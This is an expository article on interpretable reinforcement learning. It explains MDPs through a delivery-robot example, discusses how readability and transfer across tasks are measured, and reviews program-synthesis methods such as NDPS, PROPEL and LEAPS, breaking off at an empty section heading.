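# Structured representations in interpretable reinforcement learning and how far they generalise across tasks

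## Reinforcement learning and the structure that makes it readable

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns how to act by trial and error. The agent may control a video game character, an insulin pump or a robot. At each step it observes its situation, takes an action and receives a number, called the reward. Over many steps it learns to act in ways that bring more reward. The best-known agents store what they have learned in a deep neural network, and nobody can tell by looking at the network why it produces one action and not another. Interpretable reinforcement learning tries to build agents whose decisions a person can follow, mostly by assembling them from named parts such as rules, objects, example situations and separate kinds of reward. Somebody has to choose those parts, usually for one task, and it is much less clear what happens to the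 agent when the task changes.

### A delivery robot as a Markov decision process

The standard model of a task is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities $P(s' \mid s, a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, a reward function $R(s, a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

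In a simple example, a delivery robot on a floor of ten by ten cells must fetch five parcels from fixed places without hitting a moving cart or wasting energy. The state records the positions of the robot and the cart, the direction the cart faces, and which parcels have not been fetched. The four actions move the robot one cell north, south, east or west. The probabilities cover what the robot does not control, which here is the cart. The reward is +10 for fetching a parcel, −20 for a collision and −1 for every move, because each move drains the battery.

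In their textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Sutton and Barto call a state Markov if it includes everything about the past that makes a difference for the future. The cart's heading therefore belongs in the state, because a cart rolling north and a cart rolling south may be in the same cell now and in different cells a moment later. People who remove information from a state to make it readable can break this condition without noticing.

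A policy, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, is the rule by which the agent chooses. It gives the probability of each action in each state. The quantity the agent tries to make large is the return, the discounted sum of all rewards from now on:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

The Q-function gives the return to expect from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy $\pi$ after that:

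$$Q^{\pi}(s, a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\, G_t \mid S_t = s,\ A_t = a \,\right]$$

Suppose one parcel is left, two cells east of the robot. The cart is just south of the cell between them, facing it, and has a one-in-four chance of rolling into it on the next step. For simplicity, assume the cart is out of the way after that step. The episode ends when the robot reaches the parcel, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. If the robot heads straight east, its rewards are −1 and then −1 + 10 = 9, for a return of −1 + 0.9 × 9 = 7.1. The one-in-four chance of a 20-point collision penalty lowers this by 5, so the Q-value of east is 2.1. A detour to the north takes four moves and avoids the cart, so the Q-value of north is −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 + 0.729 × 9 ≈ 3.85. A robot that picks the action with the highest Q-value goes north.

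The robot cannot do this sum at first, since it knows neither the probabilities nor the rewards. It has to estimate Q from experience. In Q-learning the agent corrects its estimate after every move by a rule that Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, gives as

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right)$$

The term in the large brackets is the difference between the old estimate and a better-informed one, which includes the reward $r$ just received and the best value available from the new state $s'$. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how much of this difference to add to the old estimate.

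### Why a neural policy is hard to read

When the task is tiny, a person can look up a state in the table of learned Q-values and see which action has the highest value. *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* (2026) uses such a table as its simple example of an agent that is readable from the start. The delivery robot's task is already too large for this. A hundred positions for the robot, a hundred for the cart, four headings and 32 combinations of remaining parcels make 1.28 million states, and therefore about five million Q-values. A person can easily read any one of these values, but there are too many to understand the table as a whole. The table also doesn't help in a state that the robot has never visited, even one that differs from a familiar state by a single cell.

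Neural networks avoid the storage problem. A network takes the state as numbers, often the raw pixels of a camera image, passes them through layers of weighted sums and returns Q-values or action probabilities, even for states the robot has never visited. But no single weight stands for the cart or the parcel. Qing, Liu and colleagues (2022) write in *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that explaining parameters one at a time doesn't scale to the entire network, so even experts don't know which features the network uses or what it does with them. Reinforcement learning is also harder to interpret than ordinary prediction, according to Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, because an action's consequences may arrive many steps later and the agent's own actions determine which data it learns from.

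Some researchers let a neural network make the decisions and build a separate explanation of it afterwards, which is called post hoc explanation. Others build an agent that is interpretable by design, so its readable parts produce the decisions. Glanois, Weng and colleagues (2021) make a similar distinction in *A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, treating interpretability as a property of the model and explainability as an operation that somebody performs on it from outside.

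The case against relying on post hoc explanation is fairly strong. Saliency maps, one common tool, highlight the pixels that matter for a decision. Rudin and colleagues compare them to an estate agent who attributes a house's price to its roof and backyard without explaining how either affects it. A map for the delivery robot might highlight the cart without showing whether it makes the robot move away or come closer. Verbal explanations can be worse. In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022) warn against plausible rationalisations that are not based on how the agent decided.

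A decision tree that imitates a trained network can be a post hoc explanation or an interpretable policy, depending on how it is used. If it only explains the network, it is post hoc, and, as Milani and colleagues note, a person then understands the approximation and not the original policy. If it replaces the network and steers the robot itself, the reader can examine the policy that acts, and its origin matters less. Imitation tends to produce large trees, though. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Research Community in Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, observe that trees have to grow deep to represent neural policies. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, observe that the extracted trees often stay too large for people to understand reliably. Whether people can understand a policy therefore depends on its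 size as well as its form. Glanois and colleagues allow that a network with a few hidden nodes may be simple enough to work through by hand, while a very deep tree is not.

The more direct route is to build an agent that is readable from the start. Of more than 250 papers published up to 2024, Saulières counts 54 under policies that are understandable by their form. Twenty of these use hierarchies of subtasks, twelve use rules, ten use decision trees and only three use programs. The main difficulty has been performance. In 2021 Rudin and colleagues knew of no general method for deep reinforcement learning that was interpretable and also performed well. *ReShap* (2026) still describes existing methods as often struggling with high-dimensional states and multi-action settings unless they give up performance.

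### The same task in four structured forms

*Structure in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mohan, Zhang and Lindauer, 2023) treats structure as side information, meaning knowledge of how a problem divides into parts. An MDP's states, actions and rewards can be specified without this knowledge, but a designer can build it into the agent. For the delivery robot, there are at least four ways to do this.

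The first is a program. The robot's whole policy might be this:

```
if cart_beside(next_cell):
    step_away_from(cart)
else:
    step_towards(nearest_parcel)
```

Here `next_cell` is the cell the robot would enter on its way to the nearest parcel. With the cart beside the middle cell, the robot steps north, which is also the action with the higher Q-value. A learning algorithm can find the order of the tests or the distances in them, but a person must first supply the vocabulary: sensors that locate the cart and the nearest parcel, the test `cart_beside`, and the two kinds of step. The policy gets its structure from a domain-specific language (DSL), a small programming language for one family of tasks, which consists of a vocabulary like this one and a grammar for combining its words.

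An object-centric state replaces the camera image with a list:

```
robot    position (4, 5)
cart     position (5, 4)    heading north
parcel   position (6, 5)
```

A person chooses which classes to list, here robots, carts and parcels, and which attributes to keep, here position and heading, and may add relations such as "beside". A perception system then has to find these things in the image. Structuring the state this way does not make the agent readable by itself, because a neural network may still turn the list into an action, but readable rules need something to refer to. Kohler and colleagues therefore ask for policies over meaningful state spaces, which for a video game means the objects in the picture rather than its pixels.

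An agent that uses prototype states chooses actions by comparison with stored cases instead of by a program's rules. The designer might store an open floor with a parcel ahead, paired with "go straight", and a cart beside the next cell, paired with "step away". The agent finds the stored state most similar to its present state and takes the paired action, so the explanation of a move is the case that the present state resembled. Rudin and colleagues describe a good estate agent who similarly prices a house by comparing it with similar properties. A person has to pick the reference cases, or at least fix how many there are and what counts as similar. The structure enters through both the states, which serve as the cases, and the choice of action, which depends on comparison with them.

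The last form leaves state and policy alone and splits the reward. In a standard MDP the reward is a single number, so a −21 on the robot's record mixes a collision with the cost of a move. The designer can name the components before learning starts and keep them apart. Milani and colleagues write this as

$$R(s,a) = \sum_{c} R_c(s,a), \qquad Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \sum_{c} Q_c^{\pi}(s,a)$$

where $c$ runs over the named components. The second equation follows from the first because the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, provided that every $Q_c$ assumes the same policy $\pi$ afterwards. For the robot and the last parcel, the two Q-values come apart as follows.

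| Action | Fetching | Collision | Energy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East | 9.00 | −5.00 | −1.90 | 2.10 |
| North | 7.29 | 0.00 | −3.44 | 3.85 |

We can now see that the agent detours north because the 5 points of collision risk it avoids outweigh the parcel's delay (a loss of 1.71) and the extra energy use (1.54) together. How the agent arrived at each estimate may be as obscure as before, since a neural network can supply all of them.

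### Two expectations about a change of task

The task can change in its layout, with nine parcels in new places, in its dynamics, if the cart starts to move two cells at a time, or in its goal, if parcels have to arrive in a set order. The robot may also move to another domain, such as a hospital ward. Mohan and colleagues write that the performance of deep agents degrades significantly when even minor aspects of the environment change.

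On one view, structure should help agents generalise because names leave out particulars. The instruction `step_towards(nearest_parcel)` mentions no cell and no number of parcels, so it applies unchanged on a floor of twenty by twenty with nine parcels, for which the table of Q-values has no rows. Glanois and colleagues make this argument more generally for states built from objects and relations. A flat list of facts fixes the number of objects in advance, whereas a rule about "any cart beside any cell" applies however many there are. For this kind of reason, Glanois and colleagues expect interpretable agents to need less data and to transfer better.

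The other half of the argument concerns shortcuts, which are cues that predict the right action in training but are not what the task depends on. If the parcels always lay near the east wall in training, a network trained on pixels may learn to steer for the wall, which a program with no wall sensor cannot do. An object list with absolute positions still allows the shortcut, because "go to column nine" is easy to express in it. If a policy does learn a shortcut, a person who can read the policy has some chance of catching it before deployment. Rudin and colleagues make a related point that when data shift after deployment, users of a black box have a much harder time finding out what went wrong. Their point is about repair, and it gives no reason to expect success in zero-shot transfer, the use of a trained policy on a changed task with no further learning.

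The opposite expectation rests on the information that the names leave out. Suppose the floor has wet patches, in different places each day, on which the robot sometimes slides an extra cell. The object list has no entry for water, so it is the same whether a cell is wet or dry, although the robot's next move may end differently. The list therefore fails the Markov condition, which it satisfied on the old floor. A policy that reads only the current list cannot tell whether a cell is wet today, and more training will not change that. A network that takes in the camera image could at least learn the difference. The program stays just as readable when the cart speeds up, but it gives the wrong result because `cart_beside` then becomes true too late to prevent a collision.

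Rudin and colleagues almost include this worry in their definition of interpretability. In their first principle, an interpretable model obeys "a domain-specific set of constraints", which can differ dramatically between domains. Glanois and colleagues are optimistic about transfer but concede that approaches with hand-designed symbols are "not very flexible" when the task or the input varies. Sutton and Barto call the choice of representation "more art than science", which suggests that a designer will not always know which details a later task will need.

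Both arguments assume that the readable parts carry a person's knowledge of the task, but they differ over how much of that knowledge still holds when the task changes. Most of it probably holds in a new layout. New dynamics can make a familiar test give the wrong result, and a new goal may need a word that the vocabulary lacks. Experiments on transfer can also mislead. A designer who knows that the test floors will be larger, and so writes `nearest_parcel` instead of "the parcel at (6, 5)", has solved much of the transfer problem before learning begins. If that robot then beats a neural network trained on raw images, the reason may be its sensors rather than its program. Giving the network the same sensors would test this.

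## How readability and transfer are measured

Saying that a policy transfers leaves open what changed in the task and what the designer kept. Suppose the delivery robot's vocabulary contains the test `cart_within(n, next_cell)`, which is true when the cart is at most `n` cells from the cell the robot is about to enter. Training on the old floor set `n` to 1, so the program behaves like the earlier one with `cart_beside`. The table shows this program under five changes.

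| Change | Trained program | Vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| Size or layout: twenty by twenty cells, nine parcels | Works | Sufficient |
| Appearance: somebody paints the cart green | Works if the perception system still finds the cart | Sufficient |
| Dynamics: the cart moves two cells per step | Causes collisions | Sufficient, with `n` set to 2 |
| Reward: parcels must arrive in a set order | Fetches them in the wrong order | Needs a word for the next parcel in the order |
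| Domain: a hospital ward with lifts and patients | Fails | Mostly new |

With the faster cart, the vocabulary transfers but the trained policy does not. On the ward, little transfers except the method. A designer can again choose sensors, write a small language and have an algorithm search for a program in it, but must redo most of the human work.

Researchers have tested some of these changes more often than others. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang et al., 2021) lists 55 environments suitable for testing generalisation. The starting state, which includes the layout, varied in 42 of them and the appearance in 29, but the reward varied in only 20 and the dynamics in 19. Only one environment varied the dynamics alone, and none varied the reward alone. Rearranging or repainting objects is easier than building a simulator with adjustable physics,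 and a new reward also requires a way to tell the agent its new goal. Benchmarks of this kind therefore more often test the changes that the robot's program handles most easily.

### A family of tasks and three ways to meet a new one

To say exactly which tasks a claim covers, Kirk and colleagues use the contextual MDP, a collection of MDPs with the same actions. Each state has two parts, $s = (x, c)$. The underlying state $x$ changes from step to step as the robot and the cart move. The context $c$ comes from a probability distribution $p(c)$ at the start of an episode and stays fixed until the end:

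$$P\big((x_{t+1}, c_{t+1}) \mid (x_t, c_t), a_t\big) = 0 \quad \text{if } c_{t+1} \neq c_t$$

For the robot, $c$ could record the floor size, the parcel locations, the cart's speed and the required order. In general, the context can affect the starting states, the transition probabilities, the reward and what the agent observes. *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025) uses a much narrower family, in which the context changes physical properties such as gravity or friction but never the reward function. Success in such a family is not evidence that an agent can handle a new goal.

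The agent may or may not observe the context. If the robot has no sensor for the cart's speed, identical object lists can lead to different next states, as on the wet floor. A policy with memory can watch the cart for a few steps and infer the speed. Kirk and colleagues allow this if it happens within a single episode.

Tasks in a contextual MDP must share the same set of actions, which rules out some changes of domain. If a hospital robot can call a lift and an office robot cannot, their tasks do not form one contextual MDP. Before running the office robot's policy on the ward, someone must decide how its actions correspond to the hospital robot's.

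For zero-shot transfer, the experimenter picks a set of training contexts $C_{\text{train}}$ and a set of testing contexts $C_{\text{test}}$. The agent learns only on the training contexts, and its score is its expected return on the others:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim p(c \mid C_{\text{test}})}\left[\,G(\pi, c)\,\right]$$

where $G(\pi, c)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ in the task with context $c$. *Explore-Go* (2024) rules out even a period of adaptation to the test tasks.

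Refitting is a more lenient test, which keeps the form of the policy but adjusts its parameters using experience of the new task, as when an algorithm changes `n` from 1 to 2. Retraining discards the policy and learns another, with either the old vocabulary or a new one. If the retrained robot does well on the ward, that is evidence for the method, but not for or against the policy it learned in the office.

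The difference matters especially for readable agents, because people want to check them before use. Kirk and colleagues point out that these audits are expensive in high-stakes settings and will probably have to be repeated after every update. A policy that transfers zero-shot doesn't need a repeat audit. Refitting may avoid most of one if it changes only one number in a short program, though someone still has to work out what the new number does. Retraining can produce an entirely different program, which people then have to read from the beginning.

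The distance between the training and test tasks also matters. In Procgen, a suite of arcade-style games with computer-generated levels, the standard protocol is to train an agent on 200 levels of a game and test it on the full range, so the new levels come from the same generator. Suppose the robot has trained on floors between 8 and 12 cells wide. A floor of 10 cells with the parcels in new places requires interpolation, and a floor of 20 cells requires extrapolation. Some cases fall between the two. If the robot has met slow carts on large floors and fast carts on small ones, a fast cart on a large floor combines two familiar values in an unfamiliar way, which Kirk and colleagues call combinatorial interpolation. A generator controlled only by a random seed is poorly suited to testing this because the experimenter cannot choose a particular cart speed and floor size.

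### Scoring the drop in performance

Kirk and colleagues recommend average return on the test tasks as the main measure of transfer, with the generalisation gap as a supplement. The gap is the average return on the training tasks minus the average return on the test tasks. It is flawed as a main measure because an agent that acts at random is likely to do equally badly on both sets of tasks, which gives it a perfect gap of zero.

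Research on altered Atari games uses a relative measure called performance change. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, define it for HackAtari, their collection of modified games. Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026), in *JAXtari*, use the same formula for games that they rebuilt to run faster and to be easier to modify:

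$$PC = \frac{(S_{\text{mod}} - R_{\text{mod}}) - (S_{\text{orig}} - R_{\text{orig}})}{|S_{\text{orig}} - R_{\text{orig}}|}$$

Here $S$ is the agent's score, $R$ is the score of an agent that acts at random, and the subscripts mark the modified and the original game.

The subtraction of $R$ makes a large difference. In Pong, two players bat a ball back and forth until one of them has 21 points, and the score is the agent's points minus the opponent's. An agent that acts at random loses almost every rally and scores about −21. Suppose a trained agent scores 18 in the original game and 3 in a variation, while random play scores −21 in both. The trained agent's lead over random play shrinks from 39 points to 24, so

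$$PC = \frac{24 - 39}{39} \approx -0.38$$

which is a drop of 38%. Without the subtraction the result would be (3 − 18)/18, a drop of 83%. That figure is misleading because it treats zero as the bottom of the scale. An agent that averages zero over many games of Pong wins as many points as its opponent, which takes considerable skill.

Researchers need to measure the random score separately in each version of the game. If the variation made Pong easier for every agent, so that random play scored −11, the trained agent's lead would be only 14 points and the drop would be 64%.

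A performance change of 0 means the agent has kept its lead over random play, +100% means the lead has doubled, and −100% means it has disappeared. One agent that Blüml and colleagues tested fell from 18 points to −15 when the opponent's paddle stood still while the ball travelled towards the agent. If random play scores −21 in both versions, this is a drop of 85%. The uncorrected formula would give a drop of 183%, which has no sensible meaning.

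Because the measure is a ratio, it doesn't show how good the agent was to begin with. An agent that beats random play by one point in the original and by two in the variation gets +100%, although it can barely play either version. If an agent scores exactly the random level in the original, the formula divides by zero. Blüml and colleagues warn that performance change cannot be used to compare how well different agents perform, so they also report the human-normalised score, $(A - R)/|H - R|$, where $A$ is the agent's score, $R$ is that of random play and $H$ is that of a human expert, so that 1 means expert level. They combine results using the interquartile mean, which leaves out the lowest and highest quarters, because a few exceptional runs can distort an Atari average.

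None of these formulas can show why a score fell. If a modification removes the targets that bring most of the points, even a perfect player will score less. Delfosse and colleagues caution that some modifications change the objective, the difficulty or the best policy, which makes comparisons ambiguous, and they want results for visual, dynamics and reward changes kept separate. Blüml and colleagues had people practise an original game and then play its variation. When people keep or improve their scores and the agent does not, the variation's difficulty is a less convincing explanation for the agent's result.

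### Asking people to predict the action

Researchers often use "readability" to mean simulatability, which is how easily a person can work out by hand what the policy will do. The direct way to measure this is to give people a policy and some states and ask which action the policy will take. *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) used this test to compare a decision tree, a decision list and a simple neural network on cart-pole, a task in which the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright. Participants predicted a policy's decisions in five sample states and then rated how interpretable and usable they found it.

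Later studies also use prediction tasks. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) asked 30 people to infer a decision tree's action and recorded their accuracy and response time. All of them had training in reinforcement learning, so people without it may do worse with the same tree. *ReShap* also tests trust. Participants watched paired clips of the original policy and the interpretable one playing a game, and rated how much they trusted each agent's decisions on a five-point scale. A high rating is weak evidence of understanding, because viewers can give one without reading any of the policy's rules.

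When a readable policy imitates a neural network, researchers also measure its fidelity, the percentage of states in which both choose the same action. High fidelity does not guarantee a good policy. A tree with 95% fidelity could differ from the network only in the states where the cart is close, and a perfect copy of a network that steers towards the east wall will do the same.

### Measuring readability without people

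Human studies are too expensive to repeat for every policy, so *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) replaces the human reader with two quantities a computer can measure. One is the time a policy needs to choose an action, which stands in for the effort of working through a single decision. The other is the size of the policy's program in bytes, a rough measure of how much there is to read.

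Kohler and colleagues used distillation to produce simpler policies that imitate trained neural networks. These policies belonged to four classes: linear policies, which compute weighted sums of the inputs; decision trees, which compare one input at a time with a threshold; oblique decision trees, which can test a combination of inputs at each branch; and small neural networks. The experiment used 15 variants of these classes and yielded about 40,000 distilled policies.

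Before comparing running times, Kohler and colleagues "unfolded" every policy into plain Python, so that each multiplication, addition and comparison appears as an explicit operation. Comparing the original policies directly would have been unfair, because software libraries carry out a neural network's many multiplications almost at once on suitable hardware, whereas a person has to do them one after another. Once unfolded, a network with many weights becomes a long, slow program, while a small tree remains a handful of `if` statements.

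The measurements led to conclusions similar to those of earlier user studies, which is the main reason to take them seriously. Across many tasks, more readable policies did not necessarily have lower returns, and sometimes they had higher ones. No policy class had the best balance of readability and return on every task, so each policy has to be measured individually. The policies were compared only on the tasks they were trained on, so the results do not show whether the more readable ones would transfer better.

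Other measures count rules and tests instead of bytes. Emunds, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making*, use the number and total length of the rules, together with the average decision path length, which is the expected number of conditions that somebody must check to reach a decision. Suppose the robot's program first tests whether the battery is low, then whether the cart is near, and otherwise heads for a parcel. If the battery is low on 10% of steps, the average path length is

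$$0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 2 = 1.9$$

A tree's total number of branches and the number of checks it needs per decision can give different measures of readability. A tree with a thousand branches may need only ten checks for any one decision, so it is easy to follow in a given state but very hard to understand as a whole.

### What the substitutes miss

Renaming `cart_within` to `f7` and `nearest_parcel` to `x3` throughout the robot's program doesn't change its speed and slightly reduces its size in bytes, so the program is at least as readable by both of Kohler and colleagues' measures. Its path length doesn't change either. But a person predicting the robot's next move would notice the difference immediately. User studies detect this difference because participants rely on the meaning of the names. They can also reveal a misleading name, for example if readers think `cart_within` measures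 distance from the robot instead of from the next cell.

Counting words also leaves out the computation behind each word. `nearest_parcel` counts as one word even if a large neural network has to find the parcels in a camera image. Emunds and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their own system, where short rules choose among skills and neural networks carry out those skills. Their measures cover only the rules, and they leave a user study to future work.

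A language model is a possible compromise, as it can read names and costs far less than a group of participants. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) examines this substitution for explanations of prediction models and warns that the language model can work out the right answer from the input alone, in which case its accuracy doesn't measure how much the explanation helped.

Human participants can also guess what a policy does without reading it. Anyone who has played Pong will guess that the paddle moves towards the ball. Blüml and colleagues describe agents that instead rely on the position of the opponent's paddle. Because that paddle usually stays level with the ball, the guess matches what these agents do in most states. To tell whether participants read the policy or guessed, a study must include states where the ball and the opponent's paddle are at different heights.

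A reader can predict a policy's action correctly and still not foresee that the policy will fail to transfer. If the cart starts to move two cells at a time, a reader can work out that `cart_within(1, next_cell)` is false and correctly predict that the robot will go ahead, without foreseeing that it will drive into the cart's path. In the prediction tasks of all three user studies, participants predict only the action. To learn whether a readable policy helps people anticipate collisions like this, researchers would have to tell participants how the task has changed and ask what will happen to the robot.

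## Policies written as programs

A learning algorithm can find a programmatic policy only if the domain-specific language (DSL) can express it, so whoever writes the DSL limits what can be learned. Researchers have tried several ways of searching for such programs since 2018, and most reported that their programs transferred better than neural networks. But Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues later reran several of the comparisons in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (2025) and found that neural networks could transfer as well.

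### A grammar for driving

Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, wrote a DSL for TORCS, a car-racing simulator. At each step the policy receives readings from 29 sensors and sets the car's acceleration and steering. In simplified notation, these rules generate every program that the search may consider:

```
E ::= C  |  if B then E else E
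C ::= c1 * P + c2 * I + c3 * D
P ::= target - now(sensor)
I ::= sum5(target - sensor)
D ::= before(sensor) - now(sensor)
B ::= c0 + c1 * now(sensor_1) + ... + ck * now(sensor_k) > 0
      |  B and B  |  B or B
```

A program starts as the symbol `E`, and the rules replace symbols until no capital letters are left. The vertical bar separates alternatives, so `E` can become a single controller `C` or an if-then-else statement containing two more `E`s. A `C` is a PID controller, a standard control-engineering tool for keeping a sensor reading near a target. Its proportional term responds to the present error, its integral term to the sum of the errors over the last five readings, and its derivative term to the change since the previous reading.

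Because an `E` can contain other `E`s, the rules define infinitely many programs. The experiments allowed up to five nested if statements. Every program in the set drives by holding sensor readings near targets, and none contains a loop.

The search produced this program for the accelerator after training on a track called Aalborg:

```
1  if    0.001 - now(TrackPos) > 0  and  0.001 + now(TrackPos) > 0
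2  then  3.97 * (0.44 - now(RPM)) + 0.01 * sum5(0.44 - RPM)
              + 48.79 * (before(RPM) - now(RPM))
3  else  3.97 * (0.40 - now(RPM)) + 0.01 * sum5(0.40 - RPM)
              + 48.79 * (before(RPM) - now(RPM))
```

`TrackPos` is the car's position relative to the centre line, which is at zero. Both inequalities in line 1 hold only when the car is within 0.001 of the centre. `RPM` is the engine speed on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the engine has held steady at 0.42 for five readings. If the car is on the centre line, line 2 applies, the target is 0.44, and the output is 3.97 × 0.02 + 0.01 × 0.10 ≈ 0.08, so the car accelerates gently. Anywhere else, line 3 applies, the target is 0.40, and the output is −0.08, so the car eases off. The last term in each line counteracts sudden changes in engine speed. If the speed had instead risen from 0.41 to 0.42 in the latest step, this term would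 contribute −0.49 and outweigh the other two.

Reading the program also gives reason to doubt that its if statement matters much. A car is rarely within 0.001 of the centre line, so line 3 probably controls the car nearly all the time. The lap times are consistent with this. When Verma and colleagues banned if statements, the lap time on Aalborg rose only from 2:39 to 2:45, and on the easier track CG-Speedway-1 it hardly changed.

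The program uses two of the 29 sensors and has no term for bends ahead. It holds the engine near one speed wherever the car goes. The accelerator program from CG-Speedway-1 has the same form, but its target engine speeds are 0.64 and 0.60, so the training track can change a program's numbers without changing its structure.

### NDPS: imitate a network, then search nearby

The obvious way to find such a program is to try many and keep the one with the highest reward. This works badly, because a small change to a program can change its reward erratically. Neurally Directed Program Search (NDPS), the method of Verma and colleagues, uses a trained neural network as a guide instead:

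1. Train a network to drive, let it drive one lap, and record the sensor readings together with its actions.
2. List short templates, which are programs with blanks in place of numbers, and fill in the blanks so that each program's outputs come close to the network's. Race the best imitators and keep the one with the highest reward.
3. Drive a lap with the current program and record what the network would have done at each point.
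4. Among programs of similar structure, find the one that best matches the network in all the situations recorded so far.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the reward stops improving.

Step 3 matters because an imperfect program gets into situations that the network never does. If the program drifts towards a wall, the network's own lap contains no example of how to recover. Without this step, twelve hours of search found no program that could finish a lap on either track. The search also found none when it could use the full programming language instead of the PID grammar, so the grammar contributes much of the driving skill as well as the readability.

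The programs were slower than the network on the tracks where both had trained, taking 1:02 against 0:54 on CG-Speedway-1 and 2:39 against 1:50 on Aalborg. Verma and colleagues then tested zero-shot transfer to four other tracks of comparable difficulty, two for each training track. The programs finished all four, but the network crashed on each after 1.6 to 3.2 kilometres. In the delivery robot example, this corresponds to a change of layout, since the car, its physics and its goal stay the same.

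### PROPEL: keep the teacher close to the program

Imitation has a weakness. The network may drive in a way that no program in the DSL can reproduce, and then even the best imitator may drive badly. Verma, Le and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning*, addressed this with PROPEL, which trains the network as a small correction to the current program. Each round has two steps:

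$$h_t = \pi_{t-1} + \lambda f_t, \qquad \pi_t \approx \arg\min_{\pi \in \Pi} \lVert \pi - h_t \rVert^2$$

Here $\pi_{t-1}$ is the current program, $f_t$ is a neural network, $\lambda$ is a small number that limits the network's influence, and $\Pi$ is the set of programs in the DSL. In the first step, reinforcement learning trains $f_t$ while the program stays fixed. If the program outputs an acceleration of 0.08 and the weighted correction is 0.05, the mixed driver $h_t$ uses 0.13. The second step uses the same kind of imitation as NDPS to search for a program whose outputs are as close as possible to the mixed driver's. The next round starts from this new program.

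Verma and colleagues proved a bound on how far the programs' average cost over $T$ rounds lies above the cost of the best program in the DSL. It is of the order

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1}{T} + \epsilon} + \beta$$

where $\epsilon$ measures the error of the imitation step, and $\sigma$ and $\beta$ measure the noise and the bias in the network's training signal. The errors do not pile up from round to round, which is the useful part of the result. The proof assumes that cost is a convex function of the policy, roughly a single valley with no false bottoms, and a real race track need not satisfy this.

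In practice, PROPEL also needed a good starting policy. It failed on several tracks when it started from a trained neural network, so the main experiments started from a simple hand-written PID controller. This controller never crashed but took 313 seconds to lap G-Track. PROPEL's programs cut the median lap time to 94 seconds, compared with 79 for the neural network. The programs were much more reliable than the network on harder tracks. On Alpine-2, the network and NDPS, which copies the network, each crashed in 92% of 25 training runs, compared with 16% for PROPEL's programs.

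The transfer test covered every ordered pair of five tracks. PROPEL's programs finished at least half of the runs on 10 of the 20 pairs, and the network did so on 2. This comparison overstates the programs' advantage, because the network usually crashed even on its training track when that track was Ruudskogen or Alpine-2. Without the eight pairs that start from those tracks, the programs reached that mark on 5 of 12 pairs and the network on 2. The network was also faster on both pairs it completed. Verma and colleagues wrote that generalisation "still leaves much room for improvement". Decision trees, used in place of the PID grammar, transferred worse than the PID programs but better than the network.

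### LEAPS: search a map of Karel programs

The TORCS programs run from the top at every step and compute one action each time. *Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies* (Trivedi, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) searches for programs with loops, which issue many actions in a single run. It uses Karel, a small world in which an agent moves around a grid with walls and picks up or puts down markers. The DSL has five perceptions, such as `frontIsClear`, five actions, such as `move`, and the control words `if`, `ifelse`, `while` and `repeat`.

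One of the tasks is to climb a staircase until the agent reaches a marker. A program for it could be as short as this:

```
while noMarkersPresent:
    turnLeft
    move
    turnRight
    move
```

The program contains neither the number of stairs nor the size of the grid, so it works for a staircase of any length.

The system, called LEAPS, has no neural driver to imitate, and it first learns to represent programs in the DSL as lists of numbers. Trivedi and colleagues generated 50,000 random programs without reference to any task, then trained an encoder to turn programs into these lists and a decoder to turn the lists back into programs. Because `repeat(2): move` and `move move` look different but do the same thing, the training rewards the decoder for reproducing a program's behaviour as well as its text. It also requires that a third network can predict the program's actions from the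 numbers. As a result, programs that behave alike tend to have similar lists.

For each task, LEAPS samples points from its learned embedding space, decodes them into programs, runs the programs and records their rewards. It then shifts its sampling towards the points whose programs earned high rewards and repeats the process. It uses the same embedding space for every Karel task.

LEAPS produced programs that scored the maximum of 1.00 on the staircase and in a maze, on grids of 12 by 12 and 8 by 8 cells respectively. Trivedi and colleagues then ran the programs unchanged on grids of 100 by 100 cells, and the scores stayed at 1.00. A neural network with the same five perceptions scored 0.00 on the large staircase and 0.04 in the large maze. Only the maze comparison is clear evidence about transfer, because the network had scored 1.00 in the small maze but 0.13 on the small staircase.

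These were also the two tasks that suited LEAPS best. Rajabpour and colleagues list its large-grid returns on three other tasks. The return fell from 0.81 to 0.21 on a task of adding markers to existing ones, and from 0.45 to zero on a task of collecting a marker from every cell. It stayed at 0.45 on a task with a marker in each corner. For the collecting task, the program Trivedi and colleagues worked out by hand is longer and more complex than most of the random programs used to build the map. A search of the map is unlikely to find such a program, although the DSL can express it.

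People can repair a program that does not fully solve its task. Trivedi and colleagues asked people to edit the programs LEAPS had produced for three tasks it had not fully solved. Three edits raised the reward by 97% on average, and five edits by 125%.

### State machines with a teacher and a student

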